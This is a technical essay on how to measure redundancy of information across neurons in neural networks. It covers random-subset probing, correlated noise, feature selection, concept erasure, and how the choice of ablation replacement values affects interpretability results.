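Training also affects redundancy, which was higher after adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, and after pre-training on a larger version of ImageNet. Dropout and a penalty on correlated activations had almost no effect, although Nanda and colleagues had expected both to spread information more widely. They also tested a network trained explicitly to make its first 8, first 16, first 32 neurons, and so on, sufficient by themselves. Randomly chosen neurons from that network also worked well, except in very small sets.

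#### From random subsets to disjoint sets

Nanda and colleagues did not run the complement test, but these results give some evidence about how it would turn out. If we randomly split ResNet50's 2,048 neurons into five equal groups, each group is a random 20% of the layer and should therefore come within about 5% of full accuracy on CIFAR-10. That gives roughly five disjoint sufficient sets at that tolerance. Accuracy varies little between random draws, so one group is unlikely to do well at the expense of another. But the argument does not cover deleting the *best* 20%, which could leave a weaker remainder than deleting a random 20%.

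A redundancy score above zero does not establish redundancy. In the earlier example of one informative neuron among noise, average accuracy reaches 90% when subsets contain 80% of the neurons, so DR is 0.20 even though there is no redundancy. Adding an exact copy of the informative neuron raises DR only to about 0.45. The complement test would find one sufficient set before the copy is added and two after.

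#### Neurons compared with principal components

Nanda and colleagues also compared k random neurons with the top k principal components, the directions in which the layer's activations vary most. When k was below about 20% of the layer's size, the principal components gave higher accuracy. Above that, random neurons did about as well. They conclude that a large enough random subset captures roughly as much of the variation as any k dimensions can. Random neurons also clearly outperformed the bottom k components and k random mixtures of all the neurons.

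The gap at small sizes shows that the useful information fits into fewer directions than the number of random neurons needed to recover it. A minimal neuron count therefore partly reflects the choice to measure along the neurons' own axes. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) made a similar comparison on text embeddings, the vectors that represent whole texts. Performance followed the same general trend whether the experimenters kept the first d dimensions, d random ones or d principal components.

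#### Losses that the average hides

When Nanda and colleagues removed neurons, a few classes lost much more accuracy than the others. They measured the inequality between classes with the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality, and found that it rose as average accuracy fell.

A tolerance on average accuracy can hide a large failure on one class. Suppose a probe is 90% accurate on each of ten equally common classes. If one class falls to 45% and the other nine don't change, the average falls to 85.5%, which is still within 5% of the original, so the subset passes as sufficient. The complement test has the same weakness, since two sets of neurons with equal average accuracy may fail on different classes and so not carry the same information. Applying the tolerance to each class separately would detect this, although rare classes need more test data.

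### Why wide layers repeat themselves

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, offer an explanation for why random subsets work. They kept a random "chunk" of w neurons in a network's last hidden layer, set the others to zero, and scored the network's own output without any retraining. For each size they drew 500 chunks. Beyond a critical size, the error followed

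error(w) − error_∞ ∝ 1/√w

where error_∞ is the error of an ensemble of 20 wide networks. Quadrupling the size of a chunk therefore halves its excess error. The average of n independent measurements becomes more precise at the same rate, since its standard error is σ/√n. Doimo and colleagues infer that a large chunk contains a complete but noisy copy of the features needed for the task, and that further neurons supply more copies whose noise averages out.

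The exponent alone is not decisive. Earlier work on networks trained without weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, found that error fell as 1/width instead. But two other measurements support the explanation. Chunks above the critical size made almost no errors on the training data. A linear map from such a chunk also reconstructed the whole layer's activations almost perfectly, and the small remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated between neurons. Below the critical size, the reconstruction errors were larger and correlated, as expected if the chunk were missing whole features.

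| Task | Neurons in layer | Critical chunk size | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a handwritten digit odd or even? | 512 | About 50 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | About 100 | 12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | About 200 | 14 |

Dividing the layer's width by the critical chunk size suggests room for about ten copies in the first network and five in each of the others. Even one copy is larger than it needs to be in principle, because the intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the layer's activation patterns, is far below the critical chunk size in all three networks.

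If this account is right, the plateau in such a layer is never perfectly flat, because each extra copy lowers the error slightly. I(Y; R | S) is therefore small but not zero, and with a strict enough tolerance the minimal set would include the copies.

The copies appeared only when the network was wide and was trained with weight decay until it made no errors on its training data. In one CIFAR-10 network, training error reached zero after about 160 passes through the data, and random chunks of 128 and 256 neurons reached zero error over the next 20 passes. Without weight decay, the 1/√w pattern was absent.

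It was also absent from ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, even after Doimo and colleagues widened the last layer to 8,192 neurons. The network still misclassified about 8% of its training images, and 4,096 neurons could not reconstruct the rest of the layer as they had in the smaller tasks. Nanda and colleagues did find redundancy in ResNet50, but by a different standard. They trained a new probe for every subset and accepted a loss of 5% or 10%, while Doimo and colleagues left the output weights alone and looked for complete copies with independent noise. Both findings can hold because a layer can have many subsets that are good enough for a retrained probe without containing a full copy of itself.

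### Code models and two meanings of "redundant"

Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundancy and Concept Analysis for Code-trained Language Models*, applied neuron selection to seven models, most of them trained on code, with 9,984 neurons each. They conclude that more than 95% of the neurons are redundant for their tasks. But they use "redundant" both for neurons similar to others and for neurons irrelevant to the task, and a plateau does not distinguish between these two cases.

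They also report that several different subsets match the accuracy of the full set. GraphCodeBERT, for example, gave these results when the probe had to assign pieces of Java code to six classes, such as keyword or number:

| Neurons given to the probe | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All 9,984 | 88.38 |
| 209 with the largest probe weights | 88.48 |
| All 768 in layer 0 | 88.53 |
| 599 selected from layer 0 | 89.26 |

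These subsets differ but overlap. The 599 neurons are part of the 768, and the top 209 may include some of them too. The table therefore shows that more than one set of neurons is sufficient, but not that the layers hold independent copies of the information. Deleting the 209 neurons and training a new probe on the other 9,775 would test that. Layer 0, the embedding layer, also succeeds, which suggests that the task needs little more than the identity of each piece of code.

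The code-search results show why probe accuracy should first be compared with chance. The task has two classes, and probes on all the neurons scored between 46.5% and 54.1% on 604 test items, which is close to guessing if the classes are about equally common. Almost any subset of neurons would match such a baseline, so matching it after removing 95% of the neurons is not evidence of where the information is.

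### Harmful dimensions as a rival explanation

Takeshita and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation other than redundancy for the success of random subsets. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, they tested six text encoders on 26 retrieval and classification tasks. Removing a random half of the dimensions lowered performance by less than 10%. They then removed dimensions one at a time, and for 430 of the 1,024 dimensions in the encoder E5-large, this improved average classification performance. They suggest that random removal does little damage because it takes away harmful dimensions along with useful ones, and they found that correlation between dimensions did not explain the result.

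Harmful dimensions may well contribute, but the experiment can't rule out redundancy. Removing one dimension at a time detects redundancy poorly, because a duplicated neuron looks useless while its duplicate is still there. The individual effects were also tiny, well under 0.001 on a score of about 0.714. More importantly, when a random half of the dimensions is removed, the remaining half is also random. If each half typically keeps more than 90% of the performance, two disjoint sets can each provide most of what the tasks require, however many harmful dimensions there are.

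### Concentrated and widespread at once

Information can be denser in some neurons and still be present almost everywhere. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, using the hidden states of all layers in six language models. It used a sparse probe to select between 0.01% and 0.5% of the neurons, trained a new probe on each selection, and compared it with probes on 30 random sets of the same size. Probes on the selected neurons performed well even at 0.01%, or about ten neurons, and beat those on random sets, especially at the smallest sizes. However, the random sets also carried some of the signal.

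Wang and colleagues conclude that grammaticality can potentially be localised to a handful of neurons. Their random baseline supports a weaker claim, that a handful of neurons carry unusually large amounts of a signal that many others share. Testing the remaining neurons alone would show how much accuracy depends on the selected ones.

The same can happen with even smaller sets. *Few Dimensions are Enough* (2025) looked for the best sets of two or three dimensions in BERT models fine-tuned for particular tasks. On every task except MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the best set performed nearly as well as all the dimensions together, and several different pairs gave comparable results. Redundancy was similar in models trained without dropout, which agrees with what Nanda and colleagues found in image networks.

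Ablation raises the same question about the running network. Shilov and colleagues ablated all 64 combinations of their six vowel neurons and found that several preserved the prediction, but another group of neurons depended critically on one neuron.

However, a network that survives the loss of any one neuron doesn't necessarily contain copies of that neuron. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) points out that many units may compute the same thing, or one computation may be spread across many units so that none performs it alone. Removing single units can't distinguish these cases, so the paper rebuilds the output of a block of units from a limited number of directions. The block is repeating a few operations if a few directions restore the model's performance, but the computation is distributed if performance returns only as the number of directions grows. Early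 layers were largely redundant, but layers 9 and 10 needed about 256 directions. In those later layers, the directions that varied most were not the ones the model relied on for its predictions, so using variance to find important units picked the wrong ones.

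## Handling correlated neurons

Neurons can be correlated without being copies of one another. Correlation makes the ranking of neurons within a correlated group partly arbitrary, and it can also flatten the subset curve directly. If many neurons share the same noise, a probe on all of them may be barely more accurate than a probe on a hundred, even when every neuron is equally informative.

### One sentence can change the selected neuron

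Suppose a linear probe predicts the tense (+1 for past, −1 for present) from two neurons, A and B, whose values are always +1 or −1. The training set has 1,000 sentences, and neuron A matches the tense in 900 of them. Neuron B has the same value as A in every sentence except one, where A is right and B is wrong. Training minimises the mean squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights (L1), 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights (L2), or both penalties (elastic net). With no constant term in the probe, the weights are:

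| Penalty | Weight of A | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| L2 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Elastic net | 0.37 | 0.35 |

If the one sentence where the neurons differ is replaced with a sentence that B gets right and A gets wrong, the two weights swap in every row. With L1, neuron A goes from being the only neuron selected to having no weight, although 999 of the 1,000 sentences are unchanged. With the other penalties, the order also changes, but both neurons keep similar weights.

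Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, explain the difference. If two neurons are identical, the L1 penalty doesn't determine a unique answer, because any division of the total weight between them gives the same loss as long as neither share is negative relative to the total. Adding an L2 term forces the two weights to be equal. For neurons that are merely similar, they prove a bound for probes trained on squared error:

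|β_i − β_j| ≤ (‖y‖₁ / λ₂) √(2(1 − ρ))

Here β_i and β_j are the weights, ρ is the correlation between the two neurons, ‖y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the labels, and λ₂ is the strength of the L2 penalty. The bound assumes centred labels and neurons scaled so that their squared activations sum to 1. It follows from the condition for a minimum, where the L1 terms cancel if the two weights have the same sign. Then λ₂(β_i − β_j) equals the sum over items of the probe's error times the difference between the two activations. As a vector across items, that difference has length √(2(1 − ρ)), which shrinks to zero as ρ approaches 1. Zou and Hastie required the weights to have the same sign, but Zhou (2013), in *On grouping effect of elastic net*, showed that the bound also holds when the signs differ.

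The guarantee is useful only if λ₂ is large enough. In their study of BERT and XLNet, Dalvi and colleagues set both penalties to 0.00001, which is far too small for a bound of this kind to ensure that correlated neurons get similar weights. A probe's use of elastic net therefore doesn't show that it treats groups of neurons evenly.

In squared-error regression with more neurons than training items, an L1 penalty alone also selects at most as many neurons as there are items, according to Zou and Hastie. A small dataset can therefore cap the size of the selected set, regardless of how many neurons the network uses.

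Because an L2 penalty spreads weight across correlated neurons, ranking by L2 weights can push a whole group of good neurons down the list. If the layer has ten identical copies of neuron A instead of one near-copy, each copy gets a weight of only 0.079. An unrelated neuron whose correlation with the tense is 0.1 gets 0.091, so it outranks all ten. Ranking by L1 weights can instead omit good neurons because a near-copy took their place.

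Correlation between neurons may also explain why some ranking methods agree less with the others in the last layers of language models. Fan and colleagues combined the rankings from all the methods they compared and scored each method by its overlap with this consensus. From layer 6 to layer 12 of BERT, the score fell from 0.544 to 0.391 for elastic net, but from 0.550 to 0.515 for difference of class means, which scores each neuron separately. In the last layer of RoBERTa, a related model, the L2 probe scored 0.510 and elastic net 0.380. Fan and colleagues suggest that the last layers consist of highly correlated neurons, which L2 handles better. The scores are indirect evidence for this, and computing the correlations in each layer would test it more directly.

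### Shared noise flattens the curve

Neuroscientists use "noise" for the variation in a neuron's response when the same stimulus is repeated. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke (2021) note in *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations* that this variation doesn't have to be random and may come from unrelated activity. The counterpart in a trained network is the variation in a neuron's response across inputs with the same label, such as past-tense sentences on different topics.

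If n neurons each have noise variance s² and every pair has noise correlation r, the variance of their average is

s² [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

If n neurons each have noise variance s² and the noise in every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average falls to zero as n grows when r = 0, but only to r·s² when r is positive. This is because averaging removes each neuron's own noise but not the noise they share. When r is 0.1, the average of any number of neurons is never more precise than the average of 10 independent ones.

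The table applies this to neurons whose average activation differs by one standard deviation between two equally common classes.

| Neurons | Variance of the average | Equivalent number of independent neurons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 s² | 1.0 | 69.1% |
| 10 | 0.19 s² | 5.3 | 87.4% |
| 100 | 0.109 s² | 9.2 | 93.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.101 s² | 9.9 | 94.2% |

In a layer of 768 such neurons, probe accuracy comes within half a percentage point of its final value at about 130 neurons. Nothing distinguishes those 130 from the other 638, and a probe using only the other 638 would be just as accurate. The plateau is well below 100%, so it can't be explained by accuracy reaching the maximum the labels allow.

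Neuroscientists have long used this calculation. In *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome used shared noise to try to explain why single neurons often match the perceptual sensitivity of trained observers, even though pooling many neurons should do much better. From estimates of r between 0.1 and 0.2 in a motion-sensitive area of the monkey brain, researchers then suggested that pooling more than about 100 neurons wouldn't improve accuracy.

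### Noise that a probe can subtract

The suggestion depended on a plain average, which is often a poor way to combine neurons. *The Effect of Correlated Variability on the Accuracy of a Population Code* (Abbott and Dayan, 1999) gives a simple counterexample. Giving half the neurons a plus sign and half a minus sign before averaging cancels the shared noise and leaves a variance of s²(1 − r)/n, which falls to zero as n grows and is smaller when the correlation is higher. The signal survives the subtraction if, for example, half the neurons respond more strongly to one class and half to the other.

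In the four-neuron layer, for example, neurons 3 and 4 share the question signal, which is noise for anyone reading the tense. Subtracting one neuron from the other removes it. Lebedev makes the same point about brain recordings, where neurons that respond poorly to the signal of interest can still help to subtract noise.

A probe can also correct for shared noise when neurons respond in the same direction but with different strengths. Suppose that in a group of 100 neurons with r = 0.1, half differ by 1.5 standard deviations between the classes and half by 0.5. The average difference is one standard deviation, so a probe that averages the neurons is 93.5% accurate, as before. The best linear probe is 99.9% accurate because it can estimate the shared noise by comparing the strongly responding neurons with the weakly responding ones.

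A curve may therefore be flat because the probe ignores correlations. *Correlations and Neuronal Population Information* (Kohn, Coen-Cagli and colleagues, 2016) describes a simulated population in which information keeps growing with the number of neurons, but the information recovered by a decoder that sets its weights from each neuron's own statistics levels off. Before concluding that more neurons add nothing, a researcher should check that the curve is also flat for a linear probe whose weights are trained jointly on enough data.

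Some shared noise cannot be subtracted. Moreno-Bote et al. (2014), in *Information-limiting correlations*, found that only "differential correlations" limit information in a large population. These come from noise that changes the neurons' activity in the same pattern as a real change in the stimulus would. If a picture's orientation appears to rotate slightly from one trial to the next, every orientation-sensitive neuron responds, and no weighting of the neurons can distinguish the apparent rotation from a real one.

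The neurons in the table behave this way because they all respond equally to the label and share the noise equally. In the group with unequal responses, the noise still moves all the neurons equally, but a change of label doesn't, so a probe can separate the label from the noise.

The same limit can arise in an artificial network. If a sentence doesn't settle whether "they put it there" is past or present, an earlier layer may produce an ambiguous value that many later neurons copy. Even a probe on all those neurons can't recover the tense. Kohn and colleagues describe a similar bottleneck in the visual system, where the cortex has many more neurons than the eye uses to send signals to the brain, but can't contain more information about the image than the eye supplies.

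### What large brain recordings show

Accuracy is a poor measure for detecting these limits because it levels off near 100% even when neurons are independent. The squared separation D is a better measure. For the best weighted sum of N neurons, D is the squared difference between the sum's two class averages, divided by the sum's noise variance. Each independent neuron in the example adds 1 to D.

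Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, used a closely related measure on recordings from the visual cortex of four mice watching moving stripes. They recorded 273 to 386 neurons at a time and compared two models of how information grows. In one, it grows in proportion to the number of neurons. In the other, it follows the formula that the theory of differential correlations predicts:

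D(N) = 1 / [1/(aN) + 1/D_∞]

where a is the average contribution per neuron without the limit and D_∞ is the limit. The neurons in the table follow this formula exactly, with a = 1.11 and D_∞ = 10. D reaches 95% of its limit when aN is 19 times D_∞, which can take far more neurons than an experiment records.

The recordings showed signs of such a limit. Kafashan and colleagues estimated that tens of thousands of neurons, in an area with hundreds of thousands, would hold 95% of the information about the direction of motion. But they found that most neurons were informative, and a fraction of them was enough only because their information overlapped.

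By contrast, Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, found that information kept growing as neurons were added, without reaching a limit. They analysed 17,631 to 21,469 neurons from each of five mice that had viewed stripes at slightly different angles. The strongest patterns of shared noise overlapped with the signal, but not enough to stop this growth. In one mouse, information grew roughly as N^0.52, where N is the number of neurons, so doubling N would increase information by about 43%.

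The question remains open because both conclusions rely on extrapolation and the experiments used different stimuli. Over a limited range of sizes, a curve that approaches a limit can look much like one that keeps growing, but ever more slowly. Moreno-Bote et al. warn that differential correlations are probably very small and hidden among harmless ones, so measuring correlations between pairs of neurons may not reveal the limit. An artificial layer is easier to study because a researcher can measure D for all its neurons, given enough inputs.

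Shuffling shows whether shared noise causes a plateau. The researcher shuffles each neuron's activations separately among inputs with the same label, then trains and tests a new probe. This preserves each neuron's relationship to the label but removes the noise correlations. In Kafashan and colleagues' data, information grew linearly after shuffling. If a plateau disappears in the same way, shared noise was flattening the curve. It's best to run the comparison at every subset size, because Kohn and colleagues describe a simulated population where correlations help when there are tens of neurons and hurt when there are many more.

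### Grouping neurons before counting them

For the problem of arbitrary selection, the simplest remedy is to group correlated neurons before choosing any. Dalvi and colleagues did this for all 9,984 neurons in BERT and in XLNet:

1. Record every neuron's activation on about 44,000 words and compute the correlation between each pair of neurons.
2. Define the distance between two neurons as 1 − |correlation|, so that a neuron and its mirror image count as close.
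3. Start with each neuron in its own cluster and repeatedly merge the two clusters with the smallest average distance between their members, until that distance exceeds a threshold.
4. Keep one random neuron from each cluster and train new probes on those neurons.

The clustering uses no task labels. With a threshold of 0.7, it removed 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's, leaving roughly 1,500 and 800, without lowering average accuracy across the tasks.

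A distance of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.3, at which one neuron accounts for 9% of the other's variance, so these numbers don't mean that 85% of BERT's neurons are near-copies of others. At r = 0.1, the 768 neurons with shared noise have an overall correlation of 0.28, including the label's effect. If their noise correlation were slightly higher, they would all fall into one cluster at this threshold, and keeping a single neuron from that cluster would reduce accuracy from 94.2% to 69.1%.

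Clustering by average distance can also group unrelated neurons. In the four-neuron layer, neuron 3 has a correlation of 0.71 with neuron 4 and with each of the tense neurons, 1 and 2. If the clustering first pairs neuron 3 with neuron 4, the average distance from that pair to neurons 1 and 2 is 0.65, so a threshold of 0.7 puts all four in one cluster. A representative chosen at random could then be neuron 4, which carries no information about tense.

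Comparing the BERT result with probes on 1,500 randomly chosen neurons would help to interpret it, since random subsets of that size may do nearly as well. A comparison with clusters formed inside a single layer would also help, because some of the correlation between layers reflects values carried forward in the residual stream. At a stricter threshold of 0.3, about 95% of the clusters contained neurons from the same layer or adjacent layers.

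After clustering neurons with a strict threshold, a researcher can report "one neuron from each of these 12 clusters" instead of naming 12 neurons. To test whether the neurons in a cluster are interchangeable for the task, the researcher can retrain the probe several times, each time drawing a different representative from each cluster.

### Selection frequency and knockoffs

When a researcher checks a set's stability by repeating the selection on random halves of the training data, different runs can select different near-copies of the same neuron. If a probe picks one of five near-copies each time, each may appear in only 20% of the selected sets. A rule that keeps neurons appearing in at least 80% of sets would discard all five, although every set contained one of them. The researcher should therefore count how often a set includes any member of a cluster of near-copies. A neuron that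 appears in every set may still be replaceable, because it could be slightly but consistently better than its near-copy.

Conditional importance measures what a neuron adds when the others are known. One way to estimate it is to replace the neuron's activation with a random value that is plausible given the other neurons' activations, and measure how much the probe's performance falls. In the four-neuron layer, the other three neurons always determine the missing value exactly, so every neuron has a conditional importance of zero, even though the layer as a whole determines the tense perfectly. Replacing a whole cluster at once avoids this problem for near-copies, but not when another cluster carries the same information.

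Knockoffs extend this idea to a test with a controlled error rate:

1. For every neuron, generate an artificial partner, its knockoff, without using the labels. Exchanging any neurons with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the activations unchanged.
2. Train a probe on the neurons and knockoffs together, and compute W, the absolute weight of each neuron minus that of its knockoff.
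3. Find the smallest positive threshold T for which (1 + the number of neurons with W ≤ −T) / (the number with W ≥ T) is at most q, and select the neurons with W ≥ T.

A neuron that adds nothing given the others is equally likely to have a positive or negative W, so the number of negative values can be used to estimate how many positive ones are false. On average, at most a fraction q of the selected neurons are false discoveries.

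Correlation weakens the method because a knockoff must have the same correlations with the other neurons as its original. If two neurons have a correlation of 0.99 and the method treats them alike, each knockoff must have a correlation of at least 0.98 with its original, so the real neuron gives the probe little information that the knockoff doesn't. If the two neurons are exact copies, each knockoff is identical to its original, and W carries no information. Knockoffs for whole clusters are more effective, but they still test whether a cluster adds information, not whether a set is minimal. With q = 0.1, the procedure also selects either no neurons or at least ten, so it can't confirm a set of three.

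### Counting neurons and counting directions

A layer can represent a label along a single direction, which is a fixed pattern of changes across its neurons. If the pattern involves many neurons, they all change with the label and so become correlated. In the layer of 768 equally informative neurons, the tense could correspond to one direction in which every neuron changes by the same amount. The plateau began at 27 neurons when their noise was independent and at about 130 when they shared noise. Both numbers measure how many neurons are needed to read one direction despite the noise, not how many dimensions the representation has.

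Conversely, one neuron can contribute to several directions, as neuron 3 does for tense and question. The number of neurons needed to represent a feature also depends on the choice of axes. If a researcher rotated the 768-neuron layer so that one new coordinate lay along the tense direction, that coordinate alone would be as accurate as the average of all the original neurons.

Deleting neurons, as in the complement test, leaves the direction's remaining entries in place. The matching test for directions removes a direction from all the neurons and trains a new probe. Iterative nullspace projection does this in rounds:

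1. Train a linear probe and take its weight vector w.
2. Replace every activation vector h with h − w(w·h)/‖w‖², which removes the component along w.
3. Train a new probe on the result, and repeat until accuracy falls to chance.

The information is redundant across neurons but not across directions. With independent noise, the 768-neuron layer contains 28 disjoint sufficient sets of 27 neurons, but removing the one direction along which the class averages differ reduces every linear probe to chance.

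In practice, accuracy can stay high after the first round for less interesting reasons. If the trained probe's weights are only 8 degrees off the ideal direction, removing them leaves enough of the signal in this layer for a new probe to be about 97% accurate. The weights may also differ from the signal's direction because the probe is subtracting noise. In the four-neuron layer, the smallest weights that give the tense exactly are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2, −0.2). After that direction is removed, a new probe is still 75% accurate. A second round reduces accuracy to chance but also erases the distinction between questions and statements. The number of rounds therefore tends to overstate how many directions represent the label.

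LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, removes the linear information in one step while changing the activations as little as possible on average. For two labels, it computes

h′ = h − δ [δ·Σ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δ·Σ⁻¹δ]

where δ is the difference between the two class averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. (If Σ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.) In the four-neuron layer, this sets neurons 1 and 2 to zero and leaves the question signal in neurons 3 and 4. The class averages are then equal, so on the data used for the calculation no linear probe can achieve a lower log loss than one that ignores the activations. A nonlinear probe might still find the label.

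If deleting dozens of neurons barely affects accuracy but LEACE reduces a linear probe to chance, the remaining neurons were carrying the same linear signal as the deleted ones. LEACE removes at most K − 1 directions for K labels (one for two labels), because K class averages differ along at most K − 1 directions, so the number of directions it removes doesn't measure the representation's size.

The same limit applies to other counts based on class averages. In three language models doing arithmetic, Kumar and colleagues counted the directions along which the averages varied more than they did in 1,000 random shuffles of the labels. The median count was nine, in activation vectors with 4,096 coordinates. This method can find at most nine directions for a quantity with ten possible values, such as a digit.

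## Reading a flat curve when neurons are ablated in the running model

If a researcher ablates more and more neurons in a running network and the output stays the same, the network may not use those neurons. But other neurons may also supply the same signal, later components may change in a way that offsets the loss, or the replacement values may be so close to the normal ones that the ablation removed almost nothing.

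### Information that the model carries but may not use

Antverg and Belinkov zeroed hundreds of neurons in multilingual BERT without affecting the output, but the model only had to reproduce a word it could see in its input. Because this task is easy, the flat stretch may partly be a ceiling effect. Errors became common once they had zeroed 600 to 700 of the 768 neurons, but most of the wrong outputs were meaningless punctuation rather than the right verb in the wrong tense. The end of the plateau therefore reflected general damage and didn't help identify which neurons the model uses for tense.

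They changed far more outputs by shifting activations than by zeroing them. To change a word's label from z to z′, they added a multiple of q(z′) − q(z), the difference between the average activations for the two labels, to the selected neurons. They counted a success when the output was the same word with a different label, such as "slept" for "sleeps". For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 neurons in the Probeless ranking made 49% of the outputs wrong, and 37% of all outputs were successes. Zeroing the same 50 neurons made 1% wrong and produced no successes.

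So later layers do respond to those 50 neurons, even though the ablation curve was flat. But the top-ranked neuron was shifted by eight times the distance between the class averages, and low multiples produced few successes. A shift that large probably takes a neuron well outside its normal range, so this is weaker evidence that the model depends on these neurons in ordinary use.

The experiment also reversed the order of the rankings. The Gaussian ranking had been the best for probes on small sets of neurons, but for English tense in layer 2 it needed 150 neurons to reach a success rate of 26%, while Probeless reached 38% with 30.

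In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) found a similar mismatch in four image-recognition networks. For each layer and image class, they divided the neurons into 16 equal groups by selectivity (average activation on that class minus the average on others) and overall activity. They trained a probe on each group. Separately, they zeroed each group and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of likely answers.

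Probes did best on neurons that responded much more, or much less, to the class than to other images. Yet zeroing the neurons that responded much less had no effect on recognising the class. Zeroing the group that was both most selective and most active caused most of the damage. In one layer of AlexNet, it pushed "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places in the ranking.

Hayne and colleagues conclude that selectivity and activity together predict how much a network relies on a group of neurons. But part of this pattern may come from ablating neurons by setting them to zero. A neuron that is nearly silent for bookcases is already close to zero, so zeroing it changes its activation much less than zeroing a highly active neuron would. Repeating the experiment with mean ablation would show how much of the pattern remains.

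### The replacement value can decide the result

Suppose again that the later layers of the four-neuron network get the tense only from neuron 2. The effect of ablating that neuron depends entirely on what replaces its activation:

| Replacement for neuron 2 | Accuracy on tense |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50% |
| Its mean | 50% |
| Its value on a sentence drawn at random from all four | 50% |
| Its value on a sentence in the same tense | 100% |
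| Its value on a sentence in the other tense | 0% |

A researcher who resampled only from sentences in the same tense would see a perfectly flat curve for the one neuron that matters.

Ablation can also make a neuron look informative when it isn't. A neuron's activation is c + s, where c is its average and s is the part that varies between inputs. Mean ablation removes s, but zero ablation removes c as well. If later layers depend on c, zeroing the neuron hurts performance even when s carries no information.

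Yavuz found a clear case of this in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The model answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, and Yavuz measured the margin, the model's score for the right option minus its score for the wrong one. Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons, largely by how much zeroing each one reduced the margin. Zeroing all 12 cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. The group also passed other common checks. Its effect carried over to rephrased questions, and on ten new questions the margin fell by 24%. But when Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' values with their values from other capital questions, or with their average over those questions, the margin changed by 1% or less.

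The neurons' activations hardly varied across questions. They were typically 2.53 in size and differed from their average on the other questions by only 0.12. Mean ablation therefore changed them about a twentieth as much as zeroing did. If the margin responded in proportion, the 27% loss from zeroing would shrink to just over 1% under mean ablation, close to what Yavuz measured.

These neurons behave like a constant that later layers depend on, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carry information about the particular question. The minimal set would probably include them if the subset curve were made with zeros, but not if it were made with resampled values. The resampling result holds only for the inputs that supplied the values. If the neurons signal that the text is a two-option question, only values from other kinds of text would reveal it. In Yavuz's second study, on two-step questions,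 resampling could do as much damage as zeroing.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all replacement values on one scale. They pair each prompt with a partner that has the opposite answer, such as a true statement and a false version of it. If a neuron's activation is a on the prompt and a′ on its partner, replacing it with v gives a dose of

λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′)

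A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value on the other statement in the pair. If a neuron's activation is 2.6 on the true statement and 2.4 on the false one, zeroing it is a dose of −25 on the true statement and +25 on the false one. This makes both statements look far more false than any normal input, rather than erasing the neuron's signal. Mean ablation is a dose close to 0 on average, but it can also be a large dose for pairs with a small difference in activation.

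The choice of replacement value matters less for some conclusions than for others. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models use different neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each of 46 tasks, they found the 0.1% of MLP neurons that seemed to matter most, then ablated them while the model did a different task. Their main method was counterfactual ablation, which sets each neuron to the value it has on an altered problem with a different answer, such as 86 + 16 instead of 86 + 15. As a check, they repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct using zeros and means as the replacement values. The table shows the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on other tasks from the same domain.

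| Domain | Zero | Mean | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8.5 | 6.2 | 19.6 |
| Formal reasoning | 6.2 | 8.0 | 32.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 3.7 | 1.8 | 14.9 |
| Social reasoning | 1.5 | 1.9 | 5.6 |

With all three methods, the loss within a domain was larger than the loss in other domains, which was between 0.4 and 3.6 points, so the evidence for specialised neurons doesn't depend on the method. The method does affect whether a curve counts as flat. At a tolerance of 2 points, zero ablation would make the social-reasoning neurons look unnecessary, mean ablation would make both the social-reasoning and physical-reasoning neurons look unnecessary, and counterfactual ablation would make neither group look unnecessary.

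Counterfactual ablation causes the largest losses because it both removes information and supplies evidence for the wrong answer, so the loss overstates how much the model depends on the neurons. Before interpreting a flat curve made with means or resampled values, a researcher should check how far the replacement moved the neurons from their original activations. If the distance is tiny, the experiment hasn't tested whether the model needs the neurons.

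### When later components offset the loss

Two neurons in the same layer are statically redundant if they carry the same signal and later layers use both. Ablating one doesn't change the other's activation. In compensation, by contrast, the ablation changes what other components do. Only components later in the computation can change in this way, so neurons computed in parallel can't compensate for each other.

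The best-known example is in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model predicts "Mary". Three attention heads, components that move information between word positions, help produce the right name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating all three changes the margin between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads make up for the loss. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found compensation between whole layers of a larger model and named it the Hydra effect. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda traced part of it to normalisation, which rescales activations between layers, and part to a small number of neurons. They doubted that a single mechanism could explain all of it.

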